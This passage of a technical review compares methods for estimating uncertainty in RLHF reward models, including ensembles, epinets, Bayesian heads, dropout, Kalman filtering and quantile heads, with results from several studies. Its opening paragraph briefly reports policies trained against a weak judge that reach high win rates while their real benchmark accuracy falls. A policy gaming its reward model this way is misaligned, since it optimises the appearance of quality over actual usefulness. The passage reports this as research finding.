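Such a win rate can be misleading. When Oh and colleagues trained language models with DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak judge, some policies reached win rates above 0.9 with that judge while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Stronger judges gave more moderate results. The Gemini-based simulator is much stronger than DeBERTa, so such a collapse is less likely, but Asghari and colleagues report no benchmark scores that would rule it out. They do show a math problem that the exploration policy solved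 and the offline policy got wrong, but it is one of a few examples they selected for being simple and extreme.

No human raters took part in the experiment. People disagree in less regular ways than a simulator, and they also take time to label responses. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each round has to finish before the policy can generate the next responses. If a round took an hour, all 313 would take 13 days of continuous work. Larger batches would need fewer rounds, but the policy and the uncertainty estimates would be further out of date by the end of each round.

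Other researchers can't easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". The paper leaves out the sizes of the nudge, the penalty and the learning rates, and the prompts and simulator are internal to Google.

### Follow-up work

No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), cites the Google experiment but does not run its algorithm. It tests a related idea with public models and prompts, and its code is available.

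Their method also updates the policy after every batch and uses an ensemble of reward heads. But it decides which prompts need a label at all, an extension that Asghari and colleagues list as future work. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each head votes for the one it scores highest. If a fraction q_j of the heads votes for response j, the vote entropy is

−Σ q_j ln q_j.

The entropy of the heads' votes is zero when all the heads agree and higher when their votes are spread out. In each batch, a standard thresholding method splits the prompts into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. The rater labels the high-entropy prompts, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO, but the reward heads train only on the rater's labels, which keeps their own predictions out of their training data.

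For prompts sent to the rater, the method combines the two selection rules from 2024. It draws one head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, as in Thompson sampling. It then pairs this with the response whose reward difference from the first varies most across heads, which resembles infomax.

Singhal and colleagues compared their method with ordinary online DPO, which labels random pairs, and with the earlier ensemble method of Liu, Chen and colleagues. The table gives final scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a separate language model to judge the responses and corrects for that model's bias toward long ones. The number of rater labels is in parentheses.

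| Model | Before training | Online DPO | Liu, Chen and colleagues | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

Both ensemble methods ended with higher scores than online DPO and used fewer labels. On Llama-3-8B, AERO reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, about a sixth of the number online DPO needed for nearly the same score. The method of Liu, Chen and colleagues reached that score with 9,300 labels, about a quarter of online DPO's number. These ratios come from single training runs, but they are useful because the baseline also learns online. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

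The ratios still don't isolate the benefit of estimating uncertainty. Online DPO has no reward model, whereas both ensemble methods use theirs to produce additional labels without collecting more feedback. Since Asghari and colleagues found that online learning worked much better with a reward model than without one, some of the saving probably comes from simply having a reward model.

A control run on Llama-3.2-1B is a more direct test. Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater but chose them at random, with everything else unchanged. The win rate, averaged over three seeds, was lower than AERO's at every label budget. This is good evidence that disagreement among reward heads can identify which prompts are worth labeling. It also fits the idea that a good part of the remaining waste comes from labeling prompts on which the reward model is already reliable.

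The rater in these experiments was again a reward model, and it always gave the same answer to the same query. The method filters out ambiguous comparisons by dropping a pair if the heads' choice probabilities are mostly between 0.29 and 0.71. Removing the filter made little difference, but the filter is of little use when the rater is this consistent. It might matter more with human raters, who disagree on many pairs.

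Oh and colleagues had earlier tested a selection rule that did not measure epistemic uncertainty, and it brought almost no benefit. Together with the control run in *AERO*, this result suggests that the benefit depends on measuring epistemic uncertainty, although the experiments differ in too many other ways to be conclusive.

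## Other ways to estimate reward uncertainty

The selection rules in these experiments need only plausible reward functions, and ENN heads are one of several ways to get them. Others include putting a probability distribution on a single linear head, training several sets of small adjustments inside the backbone, switching off random parts of the network, and tracking a distribution over a few hundred combinations of weights. *RewardUQ* compared the first three with an ensemble of MLP heads.

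### A Bayesian linear head

A linear head computes the reward r = θ · φ, where φ is the embedding of a prompt and response. A Laplace approximation finds the best θ and fits a Gaussian distribution around it. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is nearly flat. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the inverse of its covariance matrix is

H = Σ p(1 − p) (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ + λI.

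The sum runs over the labeled comparisons, φ₁ and φ₂ are the embeddings of the two responses, p is the predicted choice probability, and λ sets the strength of the prior. The reward difference between two new responses with embeddings φ and φ′ has variance (φ − φ′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (φ − φ′).

This takes only one forward pass and one matrix-vector product, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026). On Gemma 2, the product takes about 13 million multiplications, or 2% of the number needed for the 201 MLPs in Asghari and colleagues' head.

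Each draw of θ scores every response, so the Bayesian linear head is an ENN with a Gaussian index and gives joint predictions. The linear epinet in Theorem 4 approaches this kind of posterior as the dimension of its index grows. An epinet can therefore improve on the Bayesian linear head only if the reward is a nonlinear function of the embedding.

One way *RewardUQ* simplifies the method is by leaving out the factor p(1 − p), because p changes whenever θ does and the whole sum would need recomputing after each round of labels. That factor is never more than 1/4, so without it each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Where the data outweigh the prior, the estimated standard deviation is half its proper value or less.

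It also computes a separate standard deviation for each response. Suppose the first entry of every embedding is 3, so that comparisons give no information about its weight, and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. For responses with embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), the standard deviation of each reward is 3.0, but that of their difference is only 0.2. This is the same additive-constant problem, and *RewardUQ* adds its centering penalty to the ensembles but not to this head. The two simplifications distort the intervals in opposite directions, so no single multiplier can correct both.

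The same approximation can cover weights inside the backbone. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fits the Gaussian after ordinary fine-tuning. It covers about six million adapter weights instead of a billion attention weights. A full covariance matrix over the adapter weights would still have 36 trillion entries, so the method compresses it. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, giving each reward a Gaussian distribution centered on the ordinary prediction.

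### Ensembles of adapters

In an adapter ensemble, each set of LoRA adapters has its own reward head and corresponds to one value of the index, so the ensemble gives joint predictions. Unlike heads on a frozen backbone, the adapters can also produce different embeddings for the same input.

The adapters take little storage but a lot of computation, because they change the backbone's internal layers and the system has to run the backbone once for each set. With the eight sets that *RewardUQ* used, scoring a 500-token prompt and response on Gemma 2 would take about 34 trillion multiplications instead of 4.2 trillion.

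The adapters may also turn out too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that random starting weights alone did not produce satisfactory uncertainty estimates. It adds a training term that increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix combining the adapters, which makes them more diverse. Prior networks serve the same purpose in an ENN.

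### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on during prediction, so each random mask of dropped units serves as an index. Joint predictions require scoring all the responses with the same mask.

*RewardUQ* uses dropout in a language model trained with DPO, where the reward comes from the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to a response. It applies the dropout masks just before the layer that computes next-token probabilities, so the backbone runs only once, but this last layer must run for every mask and every token. On Gemma 2, that layer has about 0.9 billion weights, and running it for 20 masks would take roughly twice the computation of the rest of the network.

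The main weakness of dropout is that its spread depends directly on the dropout rate and the size of the weights, but only indirectly on the amount of data. If a reward depends on one weight of 2 and the dropout rate is 5%, the reward's standard deviation is 0.46, whether the weight was learned from ten labels or ten thousand. Larger networks can learn not to rely on any one unit, which reduces the spread, but nothing ensures that it shrinks at the right speed as labels are added.

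Dropout may be good enough in practice. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) reports that epistemic networks and dropout performed about equally well in initial studies. The researchers chose dropout because it needed less memory. In their tests on trivia questions, dropout also gave the correct answer high variance when the model abstained.

### Filtering in a weight subspace

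All these methods normally retrain the model as labels arrive. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update a probability distribution after each label without returning to the earlier ones. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a reward network for 420 steps on eight comparisons and saves 200 snapshots of its weights. From these snapshots it finds 200 directions in which the weights varied. It then restricts the weights to

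θ = θ₀ + A s,

where θ₀ is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and s is a list of 200 numbers with a Gaussian distribution.

An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking hidden quantities from noisy measurements, updates the mean m and covariance C of s after each comparison. In a simplified form with one measured probability p and label y, the update is

h = p(1 − p) × (gradient of the reward difference with respect to s)

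k = C h / (hᵀ C h + v)

m ← m + k (y − p)

C ← C − k hᵀ C.

The constant v is the assumed variance of the label noise. Each draw of s gives a complete reward function, so PreferenceEKF can make joint predictions. But Zhou and Biyik describe their focus as parameter uncertainty and don't score joint predictions.

They set the label variance v to 0.07, which suits raters who make the same choice about 92% of the time. This is reasonable for their simulated labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong, but too low for most preference data. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies an average label variance of 0.137. If a reward difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then by Bayes' rule one label should reduce the variance to 0.83. The simplified filter reduces it to 0.53 with v = 0.07 and to 0.80 with v = 0.25, the correct label variance when both choices are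 equally likely.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated robotics tasks, using small MLPs and 60 queries per run. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over the whole network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) over the last layer only. MCMC samples plausible weights one after another. All the methods selected queries with the BALD priority described earlier. The table shows differences in the average log-likelihood of test labels over a run.

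| Method | Gain from active over random queries | PreferenceEKF's lead, both with active queries |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (not significant) | n/a |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

PreferenceEKF learned well from few labels, but choosing those labels actively did not help it significantly. The ensemble gained the most from active queries. With random queries, PreferenceEKF led the ensemble by about 0.16, so its advantage did not come from better query selection. Zhou and Biyik observe that PreferenceEKF was often well ahead before the first query, and suspect that the other methods overfit the eight initial comparisons.

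PreferenceEKF was faster, taking about 12 minutes for a run with active queries. The ensemble took roughly five times as long, the Laplace approximation took 355 minutes and MCMC took 780. The ensemble was less accurate partly because it was small. In a smaller test with three seeds, PreferenceEKF had a final log-likelihood of −0.22 and the ensemble −0.52 when each used five sampled models. With 100 models each, the values were −0.26 and −0.31.

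The method would be difficult to apply to a language model because the matrix A would have 1.8 trillion entries for all of Gemma 2's weights. For a single MLP head with two layers of 128 units on a frozen backbone, it would have about 96 million, which is manageable. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models of that size, and they leave a comparison with ENNs to future work. When they used labels from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods predicted well, which they attribute to differences in taste that a single Gaussian cannot represent.

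### What each method costs

| Method | Main extra cost of scoring a response | Joint predictions | Covers uncertainty about the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP heads or an epinet on a frozen backbone | Several passes through small networks | Yes | No |
| Bayesian linear head | One matrix-vector product | Yes | No |
| Laplace approximation over adapters | Gradients for the adapter weights | Yes | Yes |
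| Adapter ensemble | One backbone pass per set of adapters | Yes | Yes |
| Dropout before the output layer | One output-layer pass per mask and token | If responses share masks | No |
| Weight subspace for a head | One head pass per draw | Yes | No |

All six can therefore give joint predictions, and they do so when the program keeps the same draw for both responses instead of reducing each response's rewards to a separate mean and standard deviation.

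### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* reduces every method to an average reward and an uncertainty estimate u for each response. The interval around the average reward extends β × u in each direction. β is 2 for both the MLP ensemble and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. The ensemble has 20 MLP heads, each with two layers of 128 units.

The researchers used two families of backbones. Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general language models. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models further trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapter ensembles and dropout take more compute to train, so the researchers tested them only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters.

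They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, then trained it on two more datasets, one from Skywork with 77,000 comparisons and one from Tulu 3 with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher in ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. If a is the model's accuracy, the ranking score is

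(confident and right) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a),

where the numerators are fractions of all comparisons.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but trailed the MLP ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more. On general Qwen3 models, the Bayesian head and MLP ensemble did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout, which also train the language model. The Bayesian head and MLP ensemble improved greatly on Skywork backbones, whose embeddings already contained information about reward.

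An earlier study supports this. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) found that training only LoRA adapters on a general language model did not work well, because the model had never learned to predict rewards.

Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration differed less between methods. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was generally below 0.1, the error of a model that predicts 0.8 and is right 70% of the time. A second measure, which counts only cases where the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds, was mostly below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the MLP ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

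### What the ranking score measures

The ranking score depends heavily on accuracy, and a model can do well on it without any uncertainty estimate. A model that is right on 80% of comparisons, and is confident about half of its right answers but only a quarter of its wrong ones, scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.05/0.36 = 0.34. An ordinary reward model with the same accuracy has intervals of zero width, so it is confident about everything and scores 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.40.

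During tuning, the researchers first excluded settings with large calibration errors. This would exclude some models whose intervals are too narrow, but not those whose point predictions are well calibrated. If the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 90%, its score would rise to 0.62, so some of the Skywork backbones' advantage probably comes from better prediction rather than better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* attributes the advantage to both because these backbones also produced a larger number of confident correct answers, but that number tends to rise with accuracy too.

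The calibration measures have different limitations. Very wide intervals always pass the test of the bounds, and both measures are computed on one comparison at a time. The flat and split models described earlier both predict 0.5, so they would have the same calibration error, even though only one would learn from the next label.

### How far the findings apply to ENN heads

The MLP ensemble in *RewardUQ* has the same basic design as the ten-head ENN of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who also used a frozen general language model. Fixed-backbone methods did worst on this kind of backbone, so a pretrained reward model might have improved the ENN's results. It should also help an epinet on a frozen backbone, which can likewise use only what the embedding contains. Asghari and colleagues partly avoid this limitation by training the backbone as labels arrive.

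However, Skywork's reward model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 420 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. A team that can download the model doesn't have to pay for those labels, but they help only if the team's raters have preferences similar to those in Skywork's data. A team that collects labels on an unusual subject may have no suitable reward model to start from.

The comparison is weaker evidence on whether ENN heads estimate uncertainty better than the alternatives, because it includes no epinet and its MLP ensemble has no prior networks. Tuning also removed other safeguards. It switched off the pull toward each head's starting weights on two of the six general backbones and the centering penalty on three others.

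Using separate intervals matters even when centering works imperfectly. If two rewards have independent errors and equal standard deviations, combining their intervals overstates the uncertainty of the difference by 41%. If the errors are positively correlated, the overstatement can be arbitrarily large. A method that captures shared errors well would therefore gain nothing from doing so in this test.

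*RewardUQ* also leaves out data collection, on the grounds that training a policy would make it harder to isolate the quality of the estimates. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, from an overlapping group of researchers, collects data with an ensemble of MLP heads, but it varies the selection rule, not the method of estimating uncertainty, and lists other methods as future work.

Its version of infomax also uses separate intervals and chooses the pair with the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the choice probability. With intervals of one standard deviation and no centering, it would choose the two birthday toasts described earlier (a gap of 0.97) over the two tax answers (0.76).

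Separate intervals can still help to build a dataset. Another rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other. Its dataset improved a reward model's benchmark score by 0.339, more than any other rule's dataset did, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. But DeltaUCB selects for large differences in quality, so this result doesn't show that the intervals measured epistemic uncertainty well.

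### Quantiles and calibrated intervals

Two papers from June 2026 address the quality of the estimates more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains one head to output several quantiles of the rating a response might receive, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings would fall below. Neighboring quantiles form equally probable bins. For each response in a held-out set, the method counts how many adjacent bins it needs, starting from the narrowest group, to include the actual rating. With 99 held-out responses and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest count as the number of bins for every new response.

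The resulting intervals contain at least 90% of ratings on average if new responses resemble the held-out ones. The method adds one small network and requires no repeated sampling. According to the paper, the guarantee may weaken when a policy starts to write different responses.

The researchers ranked test responses by uncertainty and measured how well each method predicted the ratings of the more certain half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

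| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Quantile head | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The quantile head did best on all three datasets, but this test favors any method that recognizes noisy ratings. The head's intervals include aleatoric uncertainty and stay wide wherever raters disagree, so a team that chose queries by interval width would end up choosing the condolence notes. The intervals also don't give the covariance between two responses, so they can't provide a joint prediction. The head is trained on ratings of single responses, which makes it harder to apply to comparisons. It is better suited to the paper's purpose of reducing the influence of unreliable rewards on a policy than to choosing which responses to label.

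Hahami and colleagues warn about the sampling error in a small ensemble's variance. This error is typically 71% for five members, 53% for the eight adapter sets in *RewardUQ* and 32% for its 20 MLP heads. A Bayesian linear head calculates the variance directly, so it doesn't have this sampling error, but the approximation behind the calculation may be wrong.

They also argue that labels lose information by recording a rater's 51% and 99% preferences as the same choice. They recommend collecting degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. Collecting degrees of confidence is more important than changing the loss, because the usual cross-entropy loss can use them just as well.
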